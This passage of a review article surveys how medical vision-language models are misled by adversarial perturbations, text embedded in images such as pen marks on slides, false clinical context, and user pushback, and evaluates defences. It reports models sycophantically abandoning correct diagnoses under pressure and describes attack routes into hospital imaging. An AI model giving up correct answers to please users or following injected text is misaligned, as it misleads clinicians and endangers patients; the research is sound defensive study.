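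The researchers tested six VLMs on 1,000 images. GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it had moved from the original answer to a different but plausible diagnosis. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL-8B, 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. GPT-5 was more resistant, and the attack scored 0.46 on its chest X-ray answers and 0.49 on its MRI answers. In one example, a brain MRI report indicated a possible tumour before the attack and described a normal scan after it.

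A tighter limit on the pixel changes weakened the attack on all three models for which the paper reports this comparison:

| Model | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Three medical interns rated how well the images kept their quality, on a scale where 3 meant noticeable changes in a readable image and 5 meant no visible difference from the original. The average was 3.5, which doesn't fully support the paper's claim that the changes are imperceptible. The main results use the loosest limit in the table, so the strongest attacks were probably also the easiest to see.

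The judge in the study compared the model's answers before and after the attack, so the score measures how much the answer changed, not whether the first answer was right. The paper labels the ultrasound results for GPT-5 and BioMedLlama-Vision "predicted", which suggests that nobody measured them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models that reason before answering are inherently more resistant, but their resistance may instead come from having encoders less like the four used to compute the attack.

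In *VSF-Med* (July 2025), Sadanandan and Behzadan generated more than 30,000 test cases from 5,000 chest X-rays, using ten kinds of misleading prompt and six kinds of image change, such as noise, faint grids, arrows and messages hidden in the lowest bit of each pixel. The image changes were preset patterns with tuned settings, not perturbations computed pixel by pixel for each scan. GPT-4o-mini and a Claude model rated the answers from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of harm, and the paper reports the results in standard deviations (σ) of those ratings.

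Llama 3.2 11B was the most vulnerable of the five models, with an average rise of 0.75σ, and GPT-4o averaged 0.32σ. The others were Gemma 3 4B, LLaVA-Med 7B and CheXagent 8B. Across all five models, the attacks raised the rating for prompt injection by 0.74σ, but raised the rating for getting a model to break its safety rules through the image by only 0.06σ. The second result suggests preset patterns do little to make a model break its rules, but it doesn't show whether they change a diagnosis.

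These figures can't be converted into a number of wrong diagnoses, and the scoring may be unreliable. *VSF-Med* reports in one place that the two judges' ratings correlated above 0.82 on every kind of harm, and in another that the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. It also reports average differences between the judges of 3.06 to 6.32 points, although two ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 can't differ by more than 4. Because of these problems, the paper is more useful as a catalogue of attacks than as a ranking of models.

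### Who could alter an image in a hospital

An attacker needs access only to the image before it reaches the model, and Clusmann and colleagues describe several ways to get it. Patients bring scans from outside radiology practices, often on an unprotected disc. Hospitals will probably send images to an outside company that runs the VLM. If a doctor uses the model in a web browser, a malicious browser extension could alter the request. Possible attackers include blackmailers, insiders and political groups engaged in cyber warfare. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the study ran its attacks in simulation.

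Embedded text is a more realistic form of tampering than perturbations. Adding a word to an image takes no technical skill, and in the tests above it worked on the newest models. A perturbation takes expertise and computing time, and may become less effective if the image is resized or compressed before it reaches the model. An intruder who can already alter scans would have little reason to use perturbations unless the hospital screened images for text.

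Text also gets into images without an attacker. Pathologists often write on glass slides in pen, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. *A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz et al., 2024) reports a survey of five German pathology institutes, each of which screened at least 100 random cases. Pen marks appeared on 18.1% of slides, and 66.6% of the marked slides had readable text, so about one slide in eight had text a model could read.

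The same team then tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 42 slide images with a correct label, a false label or none. With correct labels, the two Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o 84%, but all three scored 0% with false labels. Indirect hints also misled the models, which named the right cancer in 0% to 9% of cases when slides of ovarian cancer carried the logo of an invented prostate cancer centre, or the reverse.

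The harm depends on how often the labels are wrong, which the study did not measure. Most pen marks record what a pathologist has already concluded, so a model that copies them will usually be right. It will also appear to read tissue much better than it does, so a hospital that tests it on labelled slides could buy a model that fails on unlabelled ones.

Radiology and dermatology have similar sources of stray text. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* lists screenshots of teaching files, labels added when images leave the hospital's archive, watermarks that show the side of the body, and file names carried over from old reports.

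### Defences at the input

A warning in the prompt is the easiest defence to add, but it is unreliable. It is only more text in the input and does not necessarily override the text in the image. Akbasli and colleagues' warnings recovered half of the lost accuracy. In the pen-mark tests, telling the models to look only at the tissue and disregard labels made no significant difference. GPT-4o scored 0% on misleading slides with or without the instruction. The best result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the cancer study of February 2025, where a prompt that stressed ethical behaviour cut successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%. The other three models in that study did not improve significantly.

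Adding a supervisor didn't solve the problem either. Clusmann and colleagues had a second instance of the same model look for malicious content and correct the first answer, but the second instance received the same image, including the words in it.

A different kind of tool can also fail in the same way. Paul and colleagues built a skin cancer system in which BiomedCLIP retrieved the five most similar cases from a library. A VLM, either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or LLaVA-Med 7B, then gave its own answer after seeing those cases. A disagreement between the VLM and the majority of the retrieved cases was supposed to reveal an error. They tested this check on 344 images with a faint false phrase written over the lesion.

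The result depended on the order of the steps. In one version, the segmentation model SAM cropped the image to the lesion, and BiomedCLIP then searched with the crop. In the other, BiomedCLIP searched with the whole photograph, shrunk to the model's input size.

| Per 100 images | Crop first | Whole image |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the two wrong | about 77 | about 81 |
| Both wrong, so no warning | 55 | 35 |
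| Share of faulty cases that the check caught | 29% | 57% |

Cropping enlarged the words along with the lesion. In an example from the paper, the letters were 9.1 pixels tall in the crop and 2.6 in the shrunken photograph, and the encoders began to respond to the meaning of the words at about 6 to 10 pixels. The system made about as many errors with cropping as without it, but more of them went undetected with cropping. The question had only two possible answers, cancer or not, so both parts of the system agreed whenever both were wrong.

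Cropping might have the opposite effect when the tampering is in the background. An attack like the one in *When Background Matters* leaves the diagnostic region unchanged, so a tight crop should remove most of the altered pixels. This is an inference, not a test result, and it assumes that the perturbation does not also mislead the segmentation model that makes the crop. A later section covers that risk.

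A more direct approach is to sanitize the input by removing text before the model receives the image. The software can run OCR, paint over any words and delete the metadata. This should work well on a plain label in a corner. Hidden text is harder to remove, because the detector must be at least as good at reading faint letters as the VLM it protects. Text over the lesion is a problem even when the detector finds it, since painting over the words also covers tissue. Some text is also needed, such as the "L" or "R" that marks the side of the body.

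A hospital can run the model on both the original image and a copy without the text, rather than trusting the cleaned copy alone, and send the case to a person if the answers differ. This flags text only if it changes the diagnosis, so it ignores words such as the name of a hospital. However, correct labels can also change answers. In the pen-mark tests, the three models averaged 52% accuracy on tumour stage without a label and were nearly always right with a correct one. The two runs would therefore disagree on about half of the correctly labelled slides. The check works best with a model that reads images well without labels, because then only false text should change its answer.

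Removing text does not protect against a perturbation. The usual defences add random noise to the image, or compress and rebuild it, to try to disrupt the pattern. These defences lowered the score of Ghosh and colleagues' attack from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, which is a real reduction but far from full protection. Adding noise can also cause errors, since the tests of imaging artifacts showed that even weak noise can make a model misread a scan that has not been attacked.

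Provenance controls record where an image came from and whether anyone has changed it since, so tampering doesn't have to be recognized from the pixels. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a version for general AI systems, in which a ledger records the source and trust level of every input while separate programs clean the text and images and check the output. In a hospital, the scanner could digitally sign each image, and the VLM's software could refuse any image whose signature no longer matched. This would stop embedded text and perturbations added after the scan. It would not catch a pen mark made on the slide before scanning, or tampering with scans from an outside practice that doesn't sign its images.

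Akbasli and colleagues therefore recommend provenance controls, text-aware image handling and mandatory human review. Hidden text is invisible to radiologists and doesn't affect how they read the brain scan. Their review protects against tampering only if they examine the scan itself, because an answer altered by the text can look as coherent and confident as a correct one.

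## Misleading claims and clinical context in the prompt

False text can also appear in the question, either embedded in a premise or stated openly. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) has separate questions for the two forms. Clinical context, such as a patient history or an earlier report, can also contain false text, and hospital software may attach this context automatically.

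This section covers text that the model receives before it answers, and the next covers users who keep objecting to a correct answer. The timing matters. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of text-only medical conversations in which fabricated sources made models agree with the user more often when included with the question, but less often when presented after an answer.

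### A false claim about an outlined lesion

In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) tested a sentence against a visual cue using FundusExpert-1B, an open model for retinal photographs with about a billion parameters. The model classified each of 100 photographs as showing either haemorrhage (bleeding) or drusen (yellow deposits in the retina). Half showed each condition, so guessing would score 0.50.

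In most conditions the photograph also had an outline around the lesion, drawn by a commercial system from VUNO, the company where both researchers work. The researchers always chose the outline for the finding that was present. They could then add a sentence saying that the findings suggested haemorrhage, or one saying that the findings suggested drusen.

| Input | Haemorrhages identified | Drusen identified | Overall accuracy |
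|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| With outline | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| With outline and matching claim | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| With outline and contradicting claim | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Contradicting claim, plus an instruction to describe the lesions step by step | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Textual dominance means following the text when it conflicts with the image. Park and Park measure it as the drop in accuracy when the false claim is added to the outline, which was 0.29 (from 0.75 to 0.46). The outline alone had raised accuracy by only 0.17, so one false sentence more than cancelled its benefit. The model did not always copy the sentence, since that would have given a score of zero and it still identified two thirds of the drusen.

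Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy further. The model identified 4 of the 50 haemorrhages instead of 13, but 32 of the 50 drusen instead of 33. It already tended to answer "drusen" on plain photographs, and reasoning may have strengthened that tendency. It seems less likely that reasoning increased the false claim's influence, since that should have lowered both scores noticeably. Park and Park did not test step-by-step reasoning without a false claim, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

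Text in the prompt affected the model's answers even when it made no claim about the patient. The model identified 82% of the drusen with no description in the prompt, 90% with a one-sentence textbook description of drusen, and 72% with a description of haemorrhage. It identified 34% of the haemorrhages with no description, 36% with the description of haemorrhage, and 22% with the description of drusen. Some of these differences amount to only a few photographs, but developers often add such descriptions as guidance and assume they can only help.

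The model could at least detect marks on an image. When Park and Park put a blue marker on 30 healthy photographs, it reported the marker and its colour every time and the right location 27 times. Every photograph had a marker, so the test can't rule out that the model always reports one.

This is a case study of one small model, 100 images and two findings, and nobody compared the outlines with an expert's. The size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

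### Reports swapped between patients

*On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models in two ways. The first test kept a patient's image but replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. The second kept the text and swapped the image instead. A model that relies on the image should change its answer mainly in the second test.

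LLaVA 1.5, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2, Janus-Pro, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma classified 10,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal and 2,000 eye scans as showing glaucoma or not. Swapping the images had little effect. Swapping the text pushed accuracy well below chance, and Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 went from right to wrong on more than 60% of the X-rays. The gap was smaller for LLaVA-Med. For some models, including Llama 3.2, higher confidence went with lower accuracy when the text was false, so a hospital could not have used those models' confidence to find the errors.

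The same team added GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in May 2026. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal.

| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray with its own text | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray with text from an opposite case | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Text with X-ray from an opposite case, scored against the text's diagnosis | 0.82 | 0.82 |
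| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray only | 0.67 | 0.68 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, so at least 78% of its correct answers must have become wrong. The paper reports a flip rate of 0.62, which is inconsistent with these accuracies under the paper's definition of flip rate. Adding the X-ray to the text did not improve either model's score.

However, the test favours text, because the correct labels come from software that reads radiologists' reports, and the text given to the models often states or implies the diagnosis. GPT-5 was right more often from the text than from the X-ray, so following the text was reasonable unless there were signs of a mix-up. Worryingly, it kept relying on the text even when the report was for the wrong patient. The prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", so the experiment can't show whether the models would have pointed out the conflict if they could.

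Less relevant text did less harm to the strongest models. The researchers added up to five invented earlier reports, on the brain, abdomen, chest, wrist and knee. These were normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. With all five, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5 4B and from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5. Newer general models evidently handle unrelated reports much better than false reports about the organ in question.

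### Opinions from colleagues and experts

A stated opinion can have a similar effect. *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo on 348 cases that it had previously answered correctly from the image. A wrong suggestion from an invented colleague reduced its accuracy from 100% to 27%. An invented patient history that pointed to the wrong disease reduced it to 6.8%.

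*Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs* (Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani, 2026) introduces a larger benchmark called Med-CP. Each prompt states which answer the user prefers, how sure they are and sometimes why they prefer it. Another model, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, generated the reasons, including those for wrong answers. The full benchmark has 89,727 questions, but the table shows accuracy on a sample of 407.

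| Model | No opinion | Wrong opinion | Wrong opinion with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 71.0% | 64.2% |
| Grok | 86.6% | 73.5% | 61.9% |
| Gemini | 87.7% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 82.3% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 83.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6% | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.4% | 49.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 51.4% | 37.1% |

Xue and colleagues' results on model size are more mixed than their conclusion that larger models are not clearly more resistant. When the prompt included a wrong opinion, MedGemma 27B did better than MedGemma 4B, while the two Qwen models did about equally badly until the prompt also included reasons. Medical training also seems to have helped, since MedGemma 4B lost 19 points and Gemma 3 4B, a general model of the same size, lost 29.

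Wrong opinions reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. MedGemma 4B's accuracy at grading lesions fell from 47% to 0%, while accuracy on easy tasks such as naming the type of scan fell much less. Opinions written in the style of a radiologist or teaching physician reduced accuracy the most, and those in the style of a researcher or internist reduced it the least.

*Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, published by the Radiological Society of North America in August 2026, describes a similar study by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. They gave ten models, which the article does not name, 200 text questions and 200 questions with images, all in the style of a radiology board exam. One biased prompt offered a confident expert's opinion (authority), one hinted that the more sophisticated answer was better (complexity), and one stressed a misleading fact (anchoring).

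| Prompt | Accuracy, text questions | Accuracy, image questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Authority | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Complexity | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Anchoring | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. Scores below that mean the prompts drew the models towards particular wrong answers. The larger losses on image questions fit the idea that text overrides the image, but the models also answered fewer of those questions correctly to begin with, which made them easier to sway with a hint. The lesion grading results in Med-CP also fit that explanation.

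Models also follow false text when there is no image to override. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), misleading context lowered the average accuracy of 11 model configurations on medical text questions from 71.1% to 38.0%. Invented statements that sounded like formal rules did the most damage. Better image reading alone would therefore probably not solve the problem. (A later section looks at its causes inside the model.)

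### Why ignoring the text is no remedy

A hospital could protect a model from false text by giving it only the image and a question with no added context. But this would also withhold accurate context, which radiologists use for good reason.

Suppose that a faint line on an X-ray is four times as likely to appear in a patient with a pneumothorax as in one without. If 5% of similar patients have a pneumothorax, the line raises the probability to about 17%. If the patient has a stab wound to the chest, and 30% of such patients have a pneumothorax, the same line raises it to about 63%. The best answer changes from "probably not" to "probably", although the image is the same. A false history misleads a model in the same way, by changing the probability it starts from.

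A patient history adds information that the image does not contain. A claim about the image, such as "findings are suggestive of drusen", is someone else's interpretation of the same image, so a careful reader can check it against the image. An earlier report has elements of both, and it may describe last month's X-ray accurately but be wrong about today's.

Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, measured both the benefit and the harm of such text. A radiologist confirmed the main finding on each of 240 chest X-rays and chose a plausible wrong finding to go with it. Each X-ray then came with true and misleading versions of three texts:

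- the indication (the reason for the scan)
- a report on an earlier X-ray
- a preliminary note on the current X-ray.

The misleading versions suggested the wrong finding but kept details such as side and severity. The researchers also tested every case with an earlier X-ray from the same patient and with one from another patient. They tested most cases with an arrow pointing to the right or wrong place. This produced 2,522 paired test items. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose among 12 findings. Their average accuracy from the X-ray alone was 23.7%.

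The flip rate in the table is the share of correct image-only answers that became wrong when the text was added.

| Text, average of ten models | Accuracy, true version | Accuracy, misleading version | Flip rate, true version | Flip rate, misleading version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 29.9% | 18.2% | 31.3% | 45.6% |
| Earlier report | 33.2% | 13.3% | 28.1% | 60.9% |
| Preliminary note | 66.2% | 9.3% | 13.3% | 78.1% |

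True text raised accuracy in all three cases. The gain from the true preliminary note was large because the radiologist based it on the final report, so the note revealed the answer. The misleading version of the note lowered accuracy the most.

Misleading text also pushed the models towards a specific error. Of the answers it flipped, 74.6% changed to the finding that the text suggested. For misleading X-rays and arrows, the share was 17.6%, compared with about 9% if the answers had been spread evenly over the 11 wrong options. The mistakes caused by misleading images were therefore mostly scattered. However, nobody tested how recognizable the suggested finding was in those images, so they may have been less clear than the text.

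The flip rates call for some caution because the models were so weak. Llama 3.2 11B scored 8.3% from the X-rays alone, exactly what guessing would score, so most of its 20 correct answers may have been luck. When a lucky guess flips, the text hasn't overridden any visual evidence. True text also flipped 13% to 31% of correct answers, so some of the flips with misleading text probably reflect general instability. But excluding the weakest models barely changed the difference between text and images, which was 57 points across all ten models and 56 among those that scored at least 20% from the X-ray alone.

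These results allow a rough estimate of when withholding text would pay off. Let a_true, a_false and a_image be a model's accuracy with true text, with false text and with the image alone. Withholding the text raises average accuracy only if the share of false texts is greater than

p = (a_true − a_image) / (a_true − a_false).

For GPT-5.5 with earlier reports, the accuracies were 41.2%, 15.4% and 30.4%, so p is about 42%. For GPT-5 in the swapped-report test, p is about 25%. Few hospitals would expect a quarter of their reports to imply the wrong diagnosis, so withholding all text would usually cause more errors than it prevented. However, the estimate treats all errors as equally harmful, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses which cases to falsify.

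### Warnings, audits and training

If a model needs the text, the remaining option is to make it use the text more critically. The simplest way is to state in the prompt that the image takes priority over the text. Restrepo and colleagues tried this in 2026, and it made no meaningful difference.

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 with this instruction and with a more specific one, using 73 X-rays it had classified correctly without text. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong once the false text was added.

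| Instruction | False earlier report | False preliminary note |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| The current image is the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image if the text disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

The third instruction may have worked better because it specified what the model should do about a conflict. More than a third of the answers were still wrong, and Lee and colleagues did not test how the instruction affected answers when the text was true. It could make those answers much worse. GPT-5.5 identified only 30% of the findings from the X-ray alone, so a model that always relied on its own reading would usually be wrong.

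Dietrich's team tried two other warnings. The first, a bias audit, was an instruction to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering. The second, a worked warning, gave the model one example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer, with an instruction to avoid the same error. According to RSNA, the audit raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, and the worked warning raised it by 4.0 and 24.9. If these are averages over the three biased prompts, the worked warning brought accuracy on image questions to about 41%, compared with 59.5% for neutral prompts. Both warnings are easy to add and worth having, but a biased question can still mislead the model with either one in place.

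Telling a model to reason before answering does not reliably protect it from misleading prompts. Xue and colleagues tried four versions of this on MedGemma 4B, including taking the most common of several answers and reasoning over several turns. When the prompt contained a wrong opinion, the model scored between 55.0% and 60.2% with these methods, compared with 64.3% without them. Models trained to reason may do better. In the Toronto study, they were more accurate overall, and the other models did disproportionately worse on image questions. However, MedVLM-R1, a small medical model trained to reason, scored only 33.2% on Med-CP when the prompt contained a wrong opinion.

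Xue and colleagues then retrained MedGemma 4B with a method they call cross-modal reflection. GPT-4o received each training question with its correct answer and a user's opinion, and wrote an example of good reasoning, with steps for examining the image, assessing the opinion and explaining whether the two agreed. They trained MedGemma to produce both the reasoning and the answer. For comparison, they also trained it on questions and answers alone, and on questions with opinions but no reasoning.

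The table shows accuracy on new images from the four datasets used in training ("familiar") and on five other datasets ("unfamiliar"). The wrong opinions included reasons.

| Training | Familiar, no opinion | Familiar, wrong opinion | Unfamiliar, no opinion | Unfamiliar, wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 44.8% | 72.1% | 52.0% |
| Questions and answers | 99.6% | 91.2% | 64.3% | 44.1% |
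| With opinions | 80.1% | 76.3% | 66.4% | 50.8% |
| With opinions and reflection | 90.6% | 91.3% | 81.8% | 63.8% |

Reflection gave the best results on unfamiliar data, but mostly because it made the model more accurate in general. A wrong opinion still lowered its accuracy by 18.0 points on that data, compared with 20.1 before training. On familiar data, training on plain questions and answers protected the model almost as well as reflection, even though that training included no user opinions. A model that already reads a type of image well relies less on the user's opinion, whether right or wrong.

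## Models that give up correct answers when the user disagrees

A VLM can read a scan correctly and then switch to a wrong answer if the user disputes the first one. Giving up a correct answer to agree with the user is called sycophancy.

### How a pushback test works

Researchers measure sycophancy with a pushback test. The model first answers questions about images without any pressure. The researchers set aside the questions it got wrong, since a user who disputes a wrong answer may be helping. For each remaining question, a scripted user asserts a different answer or asks the model to reconsider, and the model answers again. The flip rate here is the share of correct answers that the model abandons after the pushback. If a model gets 300 of 400 questions right and then changes 120 of those 300 answers, its flip rate is 40%.

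Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the pushback, because models can give different answers to the same question. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on text questions. They reran each conversation with only the user's objection deleted, then subtracted the flip rate without the objection from the flip rate with it. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to about 26% of its answers with no objection.

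How often a model changes its answer also depends on the type of pushback. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's flip rate rose by 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 22 when the user mildly questioned the answer. A ranking of models based on one type of pushback may therefore not hold for another.

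### Pushback with a fake prescription

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a forged document makes pushback more effective. They used four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma 4B) and 400 yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, a public set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. When a model answered correctly, the user asserted the opposite up to ten times, and the conversation stopped when the model gave in.

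The user followed one of three scripts. In the first, the user insisted without claiming any authority. In the second, the user cited a neighbour, then a nurse, then a doctor. In the third, the user cited a radiologist and eventually a hospital review board. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a picture of a prescription with placeholder names and a "Diagnosis" field that gave the wrong answer, "YES" or "NO". The scan stayed available throughout.

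Half of the conversations also began with a disclosure telling the model that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect a real patient. Running every combination on every model took 19,200 conversations.

Without the disclosure, the models gave 6,488 correct first answers and abandoned 80.1% of them. This flip rate was 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 79.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 99.6% for MedGemma. About two thirds of all flips came at the first objection and nearly all within three.

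The prescription had opposite effects on two of the models:

| Model | Script | Flip rate, words only | Flip rate, with prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Insistent | 45.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Neighbour to doctor | 74.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Specialists | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Insistent | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Neighbour to doctor | 49.1% | 38.7% |
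| Qwen3-VL-8B | Specialists | 77.7% | 50.9% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only the first difference is statistically significant. The prescription may have added authority that the insistent user lacked, but added little when the user already cited specialists. All three decreases for Qwen3-VL-8B are significant.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription made Qwen3-VL-8B re-examine the image. They cite cases in which the model first answered incorrectly and the scripted user agreed with its mistake. The model switched to the correct answer in 47% of these cases without the prescription and 70% with it. However, the prescription always gave the wrong answer, so a model that rejected that answer and chose the opposite would produce the same results without re-examining the image. Including some correct prescriptions would distinguish between the two explanations.

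The disclosure also had mixed effects. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate from 77.8% to 47.3% when the user cited specialists without showing a document. But when the insistent user showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B the prescription, telling the model that the document was fake raised its flip rate from 89.4% to 99.6%.

### Rejecting a document and then following it

In 915 of the 3,232 undisclosed conversations with a prescription, the model rejected the document while its answer was still correct, for example by replying that it could not override the image. The model later gave up the correct answer anyway in 40% of these conversations.

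That average mostly reflects two models with very different flip rates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected the prescription in 385 conversations and later flipped in 77% of them, while Qwen3-VL-8B rejected it in 513 and later flipped in 11%. The other two models rejected it only 17 times in total.

Immediately rejecting the prescription was also a weak predictor of whether a model would keep its correct answer. Among conversations where Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the correct answer after the first objection, it kept that answer to the end in 21.1% of those where it had immediately rejected the prescription and 17.0% of the others. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 87.9% and 76.3%.

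Sometimes a model rejected the document and flipped its answer in the same reply. With the disclosure, Qwen3-VL-8B flipped 343 times in conversations with a prescription, and in 172 of those replies it called the document fake. In one reply, the model answered "No" while stating that the prescription was a fictional placeholder and that the CT scan clearly showed both kidneys.

Ahmed and colleagues list several limitations. They tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, on yes/no questions from one dataset, and MedGemma had been trained on that dataset. The prescription was crude, so a realistic forgery might be harder to reject. The user's messages also mentioned the prescription, so the test can't separate the effect of the picture from that of the words. They used keyword rules to identify rejections, and they instructed the models not to decline to answer.

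Another problem is that some of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses. The models answered 68% of the questions correctly at first, and guessing would score about 50%. If their wrong answers were guesses, about as many correct answers probably were too, which would be nearly half of the correct total. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same first answer in six identical attempts on only about half of the questions. The prescription still had opposite effects on the two larger Qwen models when the researchers kept only questions with six correct first answers, though a consistent answer can still be a guess.

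### Newer and larger models

Newer proprietary models also give in on medical images. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason before answering, on tasks that included 150 yes/no questions about pathology images. When the user objected to a correct answer to one of these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false claim in its written reasoning in 95.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 Mini in 86.8% and Gemini 3 Flash in 58.4%. Claude initially answered only 94 of the 150 questions correctly, so many of its correct answers may also have been lucky guesses.

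Across all the tasks, when these models accepted a false claim, they nearly always did so in both their reasoning and their answer, unlike Ahmed and colleagues' smaller models, which rejected claims in words and then adopted them. This makes the error harder to notice, because the reasoning supports the wrong answer.

Islam and colleagues then took cases in which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure they used. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, left the user's claim in place and asked for a final answer. This restored 79.2% of the correct answers on maths problems with figures, but only 31.4% on pathology images. A model can therefore often answer wrongly even when it has a correct written description of the image.

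Rates can be much lower in text-only medical conversations. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophantic answers in 6.99% of multi-turn trials and 2.53% of single-turn trials for open models with 24 to 235 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B stayed below 1% in both. The models, questions and scoring differ from those in the image studies, so the lower rates don't show that images cause sycophancy, but they do show that high flip rates are not inevitable.

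### Seven kinds of pressure and a filter

Guo, Lv and colleagues tested more kinds of pressure in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, first released in September 2025. They responded to models' initially correct answers with seven follow-up messages. The revised version, *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models*, has 4,995 multiple-choice questions and results for 16 models.

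| Follow-up message | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| A senior expert criticizes the answer | 60.4% |
| Other experts agree on a different option | 58.8% |
| A senior consultant thinks the answer is wrong | 58.8% |
| The family is anxious and hopes for better news | 57.7% |
| A mistake would have serious consequences | 55.8% |
| The image may have technical faults | 55.7% |
| A specific wrong option might be correct | 54.4% |

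Only the last message names an answer. The averages differ by just six points, which suggests that the request to reconsider may matter more than the reason given for it. The rates are not estimates for ordinary questions, because the researchers selected questions on which models had flipped. Some of the options are also odd. One question asks how many infarcts an image shows and offers "hematologic" and "yes" among the answers.

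GPT-4o had the lowest average flip rate, 36.4%, and the medical model MedDR had the highest, 75.1%. The four medical models averaged about 71%, compared with 54% for the nine general open models and 44% for the three commercial ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that medical specialization can make models more vulnerable. Comparisons between medical models and similar general ones give little support for this. MedGemma 4B flipped more often than the general Gemma 3 4B (67.8% against 63.0%), but LLaVA-Med flipped less often than the general LLaVA-7B (64.4% against 67.6%).

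The paper also presents a defence called VIPER. This is a prompt that makes the model work in two stages:

1. Extract the objective content of the case, leaving out criticism, emotional appeals and claims of authority.
2. Answer from the visual evidence alone, in a fixed format.

Guo and colleagues tested VIPER on cases in which a model had given in, and measured how often the model now kept the correct answer. They report an average of 40.6%, compared with 24.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the best result, 94.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, appears as 18.8% in the paper's detailed table, and the averages in that table come to about 33%.

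VIPER worked in 55.0% of cases where the message stressed the consequences of a mistake, but in only 20.3% where it gave an expert's criticism and 17.7% where it suggested a specific wrong option. It is weakest against a doctor who disagrees or proposes another diagnosis, which is probably the most common kind of pushback in a hospital. One reason is that the model that receives the message also does the filtering. Guo and colleagues report that it may invent or omit image features to fit the expert's view. The test covers only answers that were initially correct, so it can't show whether VIPER makes models ignore valid corrections.

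### Do better-grounded models give in more?

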